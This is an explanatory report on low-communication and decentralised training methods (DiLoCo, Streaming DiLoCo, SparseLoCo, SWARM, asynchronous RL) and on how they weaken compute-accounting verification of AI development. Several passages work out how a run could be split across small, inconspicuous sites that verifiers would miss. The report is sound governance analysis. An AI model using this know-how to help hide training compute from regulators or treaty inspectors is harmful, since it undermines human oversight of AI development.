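# AI training spread across many sites and owners, and what it does to compute accounting

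## Why was a large training run expected to match one declared site?

Compute accounting is a proposed way to check whether AI developers follow rules on how large a model they may train. A verifier, such as a national regulator or the inspectorate of an international agreement, estimates the computation used to train a finished model and compares it with the computation the developer's declared chips could have performed. This comparison, called reconciliation, fails if the chips could have performed far less computation than the estimate. Then either the estimate is wrong, the declaration is wrong, or the training ran on undeclared chips.

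Reconciliation used to be simple because the biggest models were trained in single, very large data centres. A verifier could go down the list of declared sites and look for one that was big enough. (A site here means one physical location whose chips share a fast internal network.) This shortcut depended on how training worked at the time and on how much power and space it needed.

### From a finished model to an amount of compute

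A language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model predicts text well. The text arrives in tokens, fragments about as long as a short word. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations spent on the process, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter ought to change takes about four more. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation behind a research group's public database of AI models, prefers this kind of count to estimates from hardware, which usually need a guess at how fully the training used the chips.

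INTELLECT-1, a model from the start-up Prime Intellect, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token. For these models, N in the formula must count only the active parameters, as it does in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that tabulates the compute of open models. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 14.8 trillion tokens, that implies about 37 billion active parameters. A verifier who used the model's total of 671 billion parameters instead would overestimate the training compute by a factor of 18.

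6ND also does not cover all the computation done after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns from text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training adjusts it according to how well they score. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the compute for this phase separately. For T generated tokens, it counts 2NT operations for generating them, 2NT for running a reference model over them and 6NT for the update. The total is 10NT, or 8NT without a reference model, and is added to the pretraining figure.

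A developer can report N and D. A verifier who doesn't want to rely on that report needs the inferred compute, meaning training compute estimated from the finished model. A verifier with the model's files can easily count its parameters, but the files don't record how many tokens it was trained on. If the developer discloses nothing, a verifier can estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute using many models whose training compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate a model's compute from its score. Epoch AI estimated the compute of 11 models this way, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method works best among models built with similarly efficient techniques, because a better technique achieves the same score with less compute.

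These estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI grades its database entries by their 90% confidence intervals, which extend a factor of 3 either way for the best entries, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for those it labels speculative. A verifier's conclusions about chips have the same margins of error.

### What a declaration contains and what a site can supply

The other side of the comparison is the declared chip stock, meaning the AI chips that an owner or state has reported to the verifier, with their locations. The most detailed template is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its register would have to include the location, type and quantity of all AI chips in the declared facilities, their serial numbers where available, and the interconnects that link them. Parties would have to give at least 14 days' notice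 before moving chips. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the treaty body certified their destruction, so a party could not explain a shortfall just by saying that the missing chips had been scrapped.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that countries report where their AI data centres are, count the chips in them and keep this registry up to date. Inspectors would check the declarations by visiting the sites and looking for a random sample of the chips. At the time of writing, millions of relevant chips were already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of them.

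Turning a list of chips into an amount of compute takes one line of arithmetic:

compute supplied = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and the network. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for typical large runs. Peak speed depends on the chip and the number format it uses. The usual reference chip is NVIDIA's H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Verifiers can convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. For instance, fifty of NVIDIA's older A100s equal about 16 H100s.

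Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B, for example, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,384 H100s, according to Rahman. At 40% utilisation, one H100 supplies about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a 90-day run would need about 12,200 of them. Meta's 16,384 could have finished in about 67 days. If the verifier had only an inferred compute figure, accurate to within a factor of 3, the 90-day requirement could be anywhere from roughly 4,000 to 37,000 chips.

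In the single-site check, the verifier takes the inferred compute, assumes the longest plausible duration for the run, and calculates how much compute each declared site could have supplied in that time. The model has a plausible origin if at least one site could have supplied enough. Otherwise, the developer has to explain the discrepancy.

Passing the check proves little, because the site may have been busy with other work. Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter version in which each data centre records what its chips did, the verifier confirms the record, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The choice of duration also matters, because training a model of Llama's size on 5,000 H100s would take about 220 days, which is slow but not implausible.

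### Why the chips had to sit together

For a long time, chips scattered over a continent could not train one model at any reasonable speed. If they could have, everything above would have worked just as well for them.

In ordinary data-parallel training, the chips hold several copies of the model. Each copy processes a different share of a batch of text and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would improve the predictions. The copies average their gradients and all make the same change before the next batch. Each step therefore sends an amount of data across the network proportional to the model's size, and in the simplest arrangement the chips sit idle until it arrives.

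Developers have had to put all their chips in one place because of this exchange at every step, according to Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. They simulated the bandwidth needed between sites to keep the chips computing nearly all the time. Data-parallel training needed 100 Gbit/s for a model of 1 billion parameters, 200 for 10 billion and 300 for 100 billion. The same need shaped the hardware. An H100 exchanges data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes per second, against 64 for a high-end gaming card. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, treats this gap as the main difference between the two kinds of chip.

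Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what data-parallel training would mean over consumer internet connections, whose upload speed is typically around 60 Mbit/s. The example is a model the size of DeepSeek-V3:

- 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches of 63 million, make about 235,000 updates.
- Each update sends one 32-bit number per parameter, once up and once down: 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, or about 4.3 × 10¹³ bits.
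- At 60 Mbit/s that takes about 8 days.
- 235,000 updates of 8 days each come to roughly 5,000 years.

All 671 billion parameters count here, not just those active for a given token, because a batch of 63 million tokens uses practically every part of the model and so produces gradients to send for each part. Epoch AI also calculated that the largest model that could complete the exchange over such a connection within ten minutes has about 600 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

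The 5,000-year figure assumes household connections and the most wasteful form of exchange. With a 300 Gbit/s line, each exchange would take under two and a half minutes and the whole series a little over a year. That is still too slow for a commercial developer, but several such lines in parallel would make it practical. Scher and Thiergart cite Google's own account of training its Gemini models across several data centres, with gradients exchanged at every step. The obstacle was therefore the cost of fast links rather than distance itself. Only a handful of companies could afford those links, and they had every reason to build one big site first.

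The calculation multiplies the number of exchanges by the size of each. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo reduce both, so its conclusion may not hold for them.

### Large sites are hard to hide

Even a developer that wanted to hide a site big enough for a large training run would have struggled to do so. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use. Such a site also needs buildings, substations and cooling plant. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents a public database that uses satellite images and permits to track the computing capacity, power use and construction of these sites. Cooling equipment is especially useful, TechSpot reported, because it sits on roofs and along outer walls, where analysts can count the units and even the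 fans. Governments can presumably track these sites better than outsiders who rely on commercial imagery.

The single-site check therefore had a backstop, because someone might notice a large site that a developer had left out of the declaration.

That backstop weakens quickly as sites shrink. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, comparable to 5,500 American homes, and they cite an estimate of around 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. The great majority of data-centre power goes to work other than AI, so a 6-megawatt building with AI chips inside would not stand out.

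### How verification proposals used the assumption

Much later work builds on Shavit's 2023 proposal, in which chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that match the fingerprints. Shavit argued that large runs were a feasible target because they leave a "large physical and logistical footprint" and are therefore usually done by sizeable organisations that can comply with regulation. To decide how many chips to sample, Shavit first works out the fewest chips that could have done the run by dividing its compute by what one chip can do in the time. This calculation rearranges the capacity formula and assumes a generous 100% utilisation. A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP spread over a year needs at least 314 H100s.

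According to an appendix to Shavit's proposal, though, the framework still applies when the chips sit in several data centres, provided the chips at each one are high-end. The proposed chip directory is organised by owner and traces each chip from the factory to whoever holds it. The framework does depend on the assumption that serious training needs specialised chips with fast links between them.

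Location matters more directly when a regime tries to avoid the expense of inspecting every computer room in a country. In Scher and Thiergart's outline, verifiers first locate the chips, then exclude facilities too small for a large run and monitor only the rest. Their own example shows the problem with excluding small facilities. Suppose a large run needs 100,000 H100s. If the chips must be together, verifiers need to monitor only data centres of that size, which are few and conspicuous. If 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each can do the same job, verifiers have to monitor those smaller sites too.

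Again at 40% utilisation over 90 days, the 100,000 chips supply about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and each small site about 1.6 × 10²⁵. If a model took the full amount to train, the single-site check would clear a developer who had declared the large site but flag one who had declared the 20 small ones, although both own the same hardware. If the small sites were undeclared, the flag would be justified, but a search for one enormous facility would find nothing. Scher and Thiergart add that a 30% cost penalty for splitting the run, an illustrative figure, would not deter a state determined to break an agreement. They conclude that verifiers should track chips from the factory onwards and use the search for data centres as a supplement.

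By 2026 the assumption was often criticised. Rahman writes that proposals for governing compute often assume frontier training needs large, detectable clusters. Epoch AI argues that compute remains easy to track when it is spread across many fairly large data centres joined by dedicated fibre, because only a few big companies can build such networks, but becomes harder to track when thousands of small contributors can train over the open internet. Epoch AI and Scher and Thiergart disagree largely because Epoch AI is considering companies that build in the open and that a government can regulate, whereas Scher and Thiergart are considering a state that is prepared to hide what it builds.

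### Many sites or many owners

Policy discussions tended to run these two situations together until Kryś and colleagues proposed separate names for them. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several physically distant pools of chips. In decentralised training, members of a community contribute the chips and no central body coordinates the process. They sort runs by the number of contributing parties and the number of locations, with an example for each combination they could find:

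| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised: xAI's Grok 3 | Distributed: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| **Many parties** | No known example | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 |

Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol fully met the definition of decentralised training when they wrote, and that most networks kept a central server or an organisation that assigned the work. For compute accounting, having many independent owners matters more than having no coordinator, so the term is more useful when it refers to ownership.

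When one organisation spreads a training run across several sites, all the chips should appear in one declaration, but on different lines. The verifier will then find no single line with enough chips to account for the model, though the lines together may have enough.

Decentralised training is harder to account for because the chips can belong to many owners. Each contributor can declare its chips completely and truthfully, yet declare far too few to account for the finished model. The contributors may also live in different countries and report to different authorities, or to none. Shavit had already noticed a version of this problem, in which several owners secretly lend a small part of their chips to a shared run and an audit of any one of them finds almost nothing. Shavit suggested that an international verifier treat all owners as a single owner of all the world's chips. This requires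 far more inspections, and Shavit expected it to be feasible only for the very largest runs.

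## How can distant sites train one model with little communication?

Sites could cut the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example by exchanging data less often or sending less each time. Methods that do either or both are called low-communication training, and they let sites train a model together over slow links. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced the best known of these methods, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). Most later methods can be understood as attempts to remove one of the original's several limits.

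### One exchange in hundreds of steps

Like data-parallel training, DiLoCo uses several full copies of the model, known as replicas, one at each site. But instead of averaging gradients after every batch, each replica updates itself alone for H steps, typically a few hundred, before the sites exchange anything. With M replicas, one round goes like this:

1. Every site starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
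2. Each site m takes H inner steps on its own data with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, and ends up with its own parameters, θₘ.
3. Each site works out its total change over the round: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites average their changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. An outer step with Nesterov momentum updates the shared parameters: first v ← βv + Δ, then θ ← θ − α(Δ + βv).
6. Every site receives the new θ and starts the next round from it.

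The change in step 3 is the old value minus the new one, so subtracting it in step 5 moves the shared model in the direction the replicas went. In the outer step, α sets how far the model moves. The momentum, v, is a running total of past average changes, and β sets how quickly older changes fade. Momentum makes the model move further when successive rounds push it in similar directions.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two replicas lower it to 0.90 and 0.94, an average decrease of 0.08. With α = 0.4, β = 0.9 and no earlier rounds, the outer step lowers the parameter by 0.4 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.061. If the replicas again lower it by 0.08 on average in the next round, v grows to 0.152 and the outer step lowers the parameter by about 0.087.

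The change Δₘ has one number per parameter, as a gradient does, so each DiLoCo exchange carries as much data as one in data-parallel training. But DiLoCo exchanges data once every H steps instead of every step, which cuts traffic by a factor of H.

Replicas may drift apart while training alone, which could make their average worse than any of them. Douillard and colleagues tested this on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight replicas that exchanged updates every 500 steps (H = 500). They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, against 15.30 for data-parallel training with the same compute and 500 times the traffic. A single replica trained for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher at H = 1,000 than at H = 50.

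This was a very small model, and the replicas started from a copy already trained for 24,000 steps, although starting from scratch made little difference. A later section covers how much extra compute larger runs need.

DiLoCo is a version of local SGD, in which workers train independently with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and average their parameters only occasionally. Stich (2018) proved in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* that this can converge as fast as averaging at every step, while reducing the number of exchanges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps. The proof covers only convex problems, where the algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Training a language model isn't convex, so the evidence for DiLoCo comes from experiments.

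DiLoCo's main additions to local SGD are AdamW for the inner steps and Nesterov momentum for the outer step. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 512 million parameters and compared their loss, another measure of prediction error. The loss was 2.69 with data-parallel training, 2.76 with DiLoCo and 2.87 with DiLoCo without outer momentum, so removing the momentum made DiLoCo's gap with data-parallel training about two and a half times as large.

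### The bandwidth for a 10-billion-parameter model

According to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), INTELLECT-1's machines trained alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates with 8 bits per parameter.

- Each exchange carries 10 billion × 8 bits = 80 gigabits in each direction.
- 38 minutes is 2,280 seconds.
- Spread over the whole interval, that is 80 gigabits / 2,280 seconds, or about 35 Mbit/s.

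This is less than the 60 Mbit/s of a typical household upload connection. According to Epoch AI, the run took 100 inner steps per exchange, so each step lasted about 23 seconds. Data-parallel training with 32-bit gradients would have needed to send 320 gigabits per step, or about 14 Gbit/s. That is 400 times the rate this run needed, because DiLoCo reduced communication by a factor of 100 and the 8-bit format reduced it by another factor of 4.

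The 35 Mbit/s figure rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that a central server does the averaging, so each site sends its update once and receives the result once. INTELLECT-1's machines instead passed partial sums around a ring. In a ring of k machines, each one sends 2(k − 1)/k times the size of the update. With the 14 machines at the run's peak, each sends about 149 gigabits, or 65 Mbit/s over the interval.

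The other assumption is that the transfer can take the full 38 minutes. In the actual run, the chips stopped training during the exchange, so it had to be fast, and it took between 1 and 7 minutes. Sending 149 gigabits in 7 minutes requires about 350 Mbit/s, and sending them in 1 minute requires about 2.5 Gbit/s. These rates roughly fit the links between the machines, which ran at 500 Mbit/s to 4 Gbit/s. By comparison, a fast network inside a data centre reaches 3.2 Tbit/s.

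The pauses also explain how busy the chips were. Chips that train for 38 minutes and then wait for 7 work 84% of the time, and with a 1-minute wait they work 97% of the time. Jaghouar and colleagues measured 83% with machines on several continents and 96% with machines only in the United States.

### Sending the model in fragments while training continues

DiLoCo reduces average traffic, but at each exchange every site sends the whole model at once and waits, so the peak load on the network is as high as in data-parallel training. In Streaming DiLoCo, Douillard and colleagues later divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanged each fragment on its own schedule. With H = 100 and two fragments, the sites exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still gets H inner steps between exchanges, and the total amount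 of data is the same. But the sites send only one fragment at a time, so the peak load falls in proportion to the fragment's size.

Sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. A site sends its changes, takes a few more inner steps, and then receives the merged fragment. Its own version has changed in the meantime, so it blends the two, for example by taking a simple average. The delay has to be short because the merged fragment is already slightly out of date when it arrives.

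Douillard and colleagues combined both changes with 4-bit updates and simulated the result. Links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s kept the chips computing 95% of the time for models from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, while data-parallel training needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The required bandwidth hardly grows with model size because larger models take longer over each step, which leaves more time for the transfer. The simulation covers only the links between sites and assumes that the networks within each site cause no delay.

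Streaming also reduces the memory DiLoCo needs on the chips. DiLoCo stores the shared parameters and the outer momentum in addition to what ordinary training stores, and this takes about two-thirds more memory. With streaming, only the fragment of this extra data that is in use has to be on the chips, and the rest can stay in the host computer's cheaper main memory. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the extra memory needed on the chips falls to about 2%.

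It is less certain how much of this works outside Google's own experiments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an attempt to overlap communication with computation without splitting the model into fragments, on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Training broke down after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the settings that the Streaming DiLoCo paper recommends. This is probably because replacing the whole model with a stale version disrupts training too much, while replacing a few layers at a time doesn't.

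*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* also finds that overlap alone gains little on slow links, because quality suffers if the delay exceeds about five steps. In INTELLECT-1, five steps lasted about two minutes, so training could have overlapped with only part of a seven-minute exchange. Splitting the model into fragments helps because only a small part of it has to arrive within those two minutes. Epoch AI estimates that a good streaming schedule would have let INTELLECT-1's links support a model about twice as large.

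### Making each update smaller

The simplest way to shrink an update is quantisation, which means storing each number in fewer bits. INTELLECT-1's software measured the average and spread of the values in each block of an update, divided the range around the average into 256 bins, and sent only each value's bin number, which takes 8 bits instead of 32. The receiving machine converted the values back to full precision before adding them, so that rounding errors did not build up as the sum passed around the ring.

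Four-bit updates also seem to be enough, but simple rounding fails below that. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) tested several formats on a model with 2 billion parameters. Compared with 16-bit updates, the loss was 0.09% higher with 4 bits, 32% higher with 2 bits and 83% higher with 1 bit.

Going further takes a different approach called sparsification, in which each site sends only the largest changes, often 1–3% of them. The danger is that a parameter that changes slowly but steadily never makes the cut, so the shared model never learns about it. Error feedback prevents this by having each site keep what it did not send and add it to the next round:

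e ← βe + Δₘ

sent = Q(Top-k(e))

e ← e − sent

Here e is the site's store of unsent changes, Top-k selects the k largest values, and Q rounds them to a few bits. A small change that recurs every round builds up in e until it is large enough to send. Setting β slightly below 1 makes old unsent changes fade.

Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to data-parallel training in *DeMo* (Decoupled Momentum Optimization). Each site keeps its own momentum, a running average of its gradients. At every step, the site cuts this momentum into small blocks and applies a discrete cosine transform, the operation JPEG uses to compress images. It then sends the few largest coefficients from each block and subtracts what it sent from the momentum. The unsent part stays in the momentum, so it doesn't need a separate store.

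Without the subtraction, the sites kept selecting and sending nearly the same values, and training suffered. A model with 300 million parameters trained with the subtraction needed 7.5 megabytes of communication per step instead of 637, an 85-fold reduction, and scored as well as the ordinary version on standard tests.

DeMo still exchanges data at every step, so every step must wait for a signal to travel between sites. Combining sparsification with DiLoCo's rare exchanges would avoid this, but Sarfi and colleagues found that the obvious combination works badly because choosing the largest changes interferes with the outer momentum. Their solution, SparseLoCo, drops the outer momentum and uses the store of unsent changes instead. Each round removes only a small part of the store, so what remains is, like momentum, close to a running total of past changes.

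They compared the methods on the same 512-million-parameter model, with eight replicas and H = 15. The total in the fourth column is the update size multiplied by the number of exchanges:

| Method | Size of each update | Exchanges | Total sent per replica | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% of values | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
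| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of values | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of values | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo almost matches data-parallel training when sites send only 3.12% of the values in each update, which cuts the data sent by a factor of about 890. Sites exchange updates 15 times less often, and each update is about 59 times smaller. SparseLoCo also rounds the values to 2 bits, a format that failed in Google's test. It probably works here because of error feedback, in which each site saves the rounding error and can correct it later.

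Two bits per value understates the size of the message, because the receiver also has to know which parameter each value belongs to. When 3.12% of values are sent, a 17-megabyte update uses between 8 and 9 bits per value sent, so positions take up most of the message. SparseLoCo shortens the positions by choosing the largest values separately within small blocks, so each position only has to identify a place within its block.

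At the same rate of compression, each site training the 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation would upload about 2.7 gigabits per exchange instead of 80. Over 38 minutes, that averages 1.2 Mbit/s. Downloads would be larger, because sites choose different values to send and each site needs all of them.

The comparison used small models, and a method that works with 512 million parameters may not work with 500 billion. However, *Covenant-72B* (2026) provides some evidence that SparseLoCo scales, as it describes using the method to train a model with 72 billion parameters.

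### Letting replicas run at their own pace

In all the versions of DiLoCo described so far, a round can't finish until the slowest site has done its inner steps, so a site that breaks down stops all the others. Failures are frequent in very large runs. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds.

Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes the lockstep. Each replica, or "learner" in the paper's vocabulary, trains continuously and never waits for the others. A central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors and does no training itself, holds the shared model. It collects one fragment at a time from the learners, merges the versions, takes the outer step and sends back the result, which each learner copies over its own version. Three rules determine whose work the synchroniser includes:

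- **Minimum quorum.** It goes ahead once a set number of learners have reported, and this number can be as low as one. A broken or slow learner is simply left out of that merge.
- **Grace window.** Once it has a quorum, it waits slightly longer in case other learners are about to report. The wait fits into time that would otherwise go unused, so no learner has to stop.
- **Token weighting.** Each learner's contribution has a weight of tokens × (tokens / steps), counted since its last update. A learner that has processed 2 million tokens in two steps gets twice the weight of one that has processed 1 million in one step.

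The grace window made a large difference when the Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a small model with eight learners that ran at different speeds. When the synchroniser waited for all eight, the model averaged 37.6 on a set of image-understanding tests, but the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, the chips were never idle, but the score fell to 25.7 because most merges included only one learner. Adding the window raised the score to 37.0, and the chips were still never idle.

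Decoupled DiLoCo's main result is higher goodput, the share of available chip time that goes into useful training steps. With 1.2 million simulated chips that each failed once a year on average, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners reached a goodput of 88%. Elastic data-parallel training, which drops the faulty part of the cluster after a failure and continues with the rest, reached 58%, and data-parallel training without elasticity reached 27%. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained through the simulated failures, scored about the same on text tests with Decoupled DiLoCo as with elastic data-parallel training.

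The team used thousands of chips, not 1.2 million, and simulated the failures with a failure rate and repair times it chose itself. The advantage depends heavily on scale. With 150,000 chips, the figures were 98% and 88%. The advantage comes from dividing a cluster into eight independent parts, so that each failure interrupts only an eighth of it, even if all eight are in the same building.

But the same independence is useful when sites are far apart and their links are unreliable. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight learners in four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as it did with all the learners in one data centre, while data-parallel training over the same links was more than 10 times slower. The team calls the comparison somewhat contrived because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the test, which a company planning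 a large data-parallel run would do.

### Splitting the layers across sites

All of these methods require each site to hold the whole model. Ordinary training with AdamW stores three numbers per parameter, or 12 bytes at 32 bits each. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 1.2 terabytes of memory before it processes any text. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) argues that this memory requirement rules out data-parallel methods for networks of individuals who own only a few chips each.

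Pipeline parallelism gives each site a few of the model's layers, so no site needs a full copy. The first site runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the output (the activations) to the site with the next layers. After the last layer, the sites pass gradients back along the same route, and each site uses them to update its own layers.

When a model is split across a long chain of unreliable computers, losing one stops the whole chain. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by having a group of machines hold the same layers. Each batch takes a new route through whichever machines are free, and faster machines get more work. If a machine disappears, the others in its group take over, and if a group loses too many machines, machines from other groups switch to it. Training continues as long as every group has at least one machine. In a test, the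 system trained a model with 1 billion parameters on cheap cloud machines that could disappear at any moment, over links of less than 200 Mbit/s.

Links this slow were enough partly because of what Ryabinin and colleagues call the square-cube law. In a simplified model where each layer is an n × n matrix, the computation per layer grows with n³, but the data to send grows only with n². Doubling n means eight times as much computation and four times as much data, so the network has twice as long to send each bit. Larger models need less communication relative to their computation, which makes them easier to split in this way.

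A pipeline still sends a lot of data because it has to transmit activations for every token, whereas DiLoCo sends updates only once per round. If each layer outputs 4,096 numbers per token at 16 bits each, an 80 Mbit/s link can carry data for about 1,200 tokens per second in each direction. At that rate, training on 1 trillion tokens would take about 26 years. Running many pipelines in parallel would shorten this, but each would need its own links.

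Compressing activations is harder than compressing gradients, because an error in one layer's output affects every layer after it. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compress activations without any error. This method underlies Protocol Models, the decentralised training project of the start-up Pluralis Research. The researchers noticed that certain weight matrices in a language model drift towards a simpler structure during training, so that their outputs vary in far fewer directions than they could. Their method imposes this structure from the start. The sending site first subtracts a part of the output that both sites can work out from the text. The rest can be expressed exactly by a list of numbers up to 100 times shorter, and the receiving site rebuilds the full output from it.

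At that rate, the 26 years in the example become about 95 days. Ramasinghe and colleagues report that training over 80 Mbit/s links progressed as well as training over 100 Gbit/s data-centre links, and that they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with its layers spread over four regions. However, restricting the weight matrices changes the model, and it is unknown whether this is harmless at much larger scales.

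This arrangement makes individual sites harder for a verifier to interpret, because the chips at any one site hold only a few layers of the model.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating answers. A machine that does this needs an up-to-date copy of the model, but it doesn't compute gradients and sends back only its answers. A 10,000-token answer takes up at most about 40 kilobytes. In pretraining, by contrast, every replica has to return an update for the entire model.

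In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines generate answers with a copy of the model that is typically two to five updates old, as Epoch AI explains, so new parameters can be sent while generation continues. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *INTELLECT-2* to train a model with 32 billion parameters, with volunteers' machines generating the answers. Because anyone could join, they needed a way to check that the answers came from the right model.

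Generation can take more chip-hours than the update, even though it needs only a third as many operations by the formula in the last section. It produces one token at a time, and the chip spends most of that time moving parameters in and out of memory. INTELLECT-2 also discarded groups of answers that contained nothing to learn from, which raised generation's share of the chips further. Epoch AI estimates that generation uses four times as much compute as training.

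The remaining communication comes from sending every machine the new parameters after each update. For a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits, this is 14 gigabytes, which takes about half an hour over a 60 Mbit/s connection. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows how to cut this to 140 megabytes, or about 19 seconds, without losing anything.

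This method relies on rounding. Reinforcement learning changes parameters by tiny amounts, typically around 0.000003 per step. The machines that generate answers store parameters in a 16-bit format, which can only represent certain values. Near 0.01, for example, these are about 0.00006 apart, so most changes are too small to alter the rounded value. The training site keeps a 32-bit version in which the small changes add up, and it sends a parameter only when the rounded value changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a reduction of about the same size, also with exactly the same parameters at the receiving end.

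This works only for machines that generate answers. The gradients behind these updates are almost entirely non-zero, so training sites that share the work of updating the model would still need DiLoCo or a similar method. The easiest arrangement is therefore to update the model at one site and generate answers at as many sites as necessary. This approach also requires a pretrained model.

### What still needs a fast network inside each site

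Low-communication methods connect replicas, but each replica of a large model is itself spread over many chips that constantly exchange data. Tensor parallelism, a common arrangement, divides each layer among several chips, which must combine their results before the next layer can start. Ryabinin and colleagues calculated that over 500 Mbit/s links, tensor parallelism would make sense only for layers more than 65,000 units wide, 16 times the width in the pipeline example.

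Another arrangement, fully sharded data parallelism, splits the stored model among the chips, which fetch missing parts from one another as needed. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* cites this as the main reason large training runs need links of nearly 1 terabyte per second between machines. INTELLECT-1 used the method only within each eight-H100 server and used DiLoCo between servers.

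The minimum size of a site therefore depends mainly on how many chips it takes to hold one replica. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model fits on two H100s, a 100-billion-parameter model needs at least 15, and a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 100. Real runs need more because activations also take up memory, but these numbers are far below the tens of thousands of chips in a large data centre.

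About 1,070 H100s could supply DeepSeek-V3's training compute in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Five sites with about 210 H100s each would have enough chips and memory, if splitting the run lost no compute. Each site would draw about 250 kilowatts, based on Scher and Thiergart's estimate for larger sites. Splitting the model's layers across sites would allow even smaller sites, but these would have to exchange data for every batch.

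## Which models have been trained across sites or owners, and at what scale?

The largest training runs that span several sites are each run by a single company, which connects its own data centres with private fibre. Runs that pool many owners' chips over the internet are much smaller, though their organisers publish far more about them. Most of the compute figures below come from the formula 6ND, which is six times the published parameter count times the published number of training tokens. For some of the largest models, the developers have published neither number.

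### Companies that link their own data centres

Google has said that it trained Gemini in several data centres, as Scher and Thiergart noted. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) describes Gemini 2.5 as a data-parallel run across several nearby buildings, probably tens of kilometres apart. In Iowa and Nebraska, one of two regions where Google groups its AI data centres, the research firm SemiAnalysis located three sites about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away. Kryś and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as their example of distributed training. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published the size or training compute of these models.

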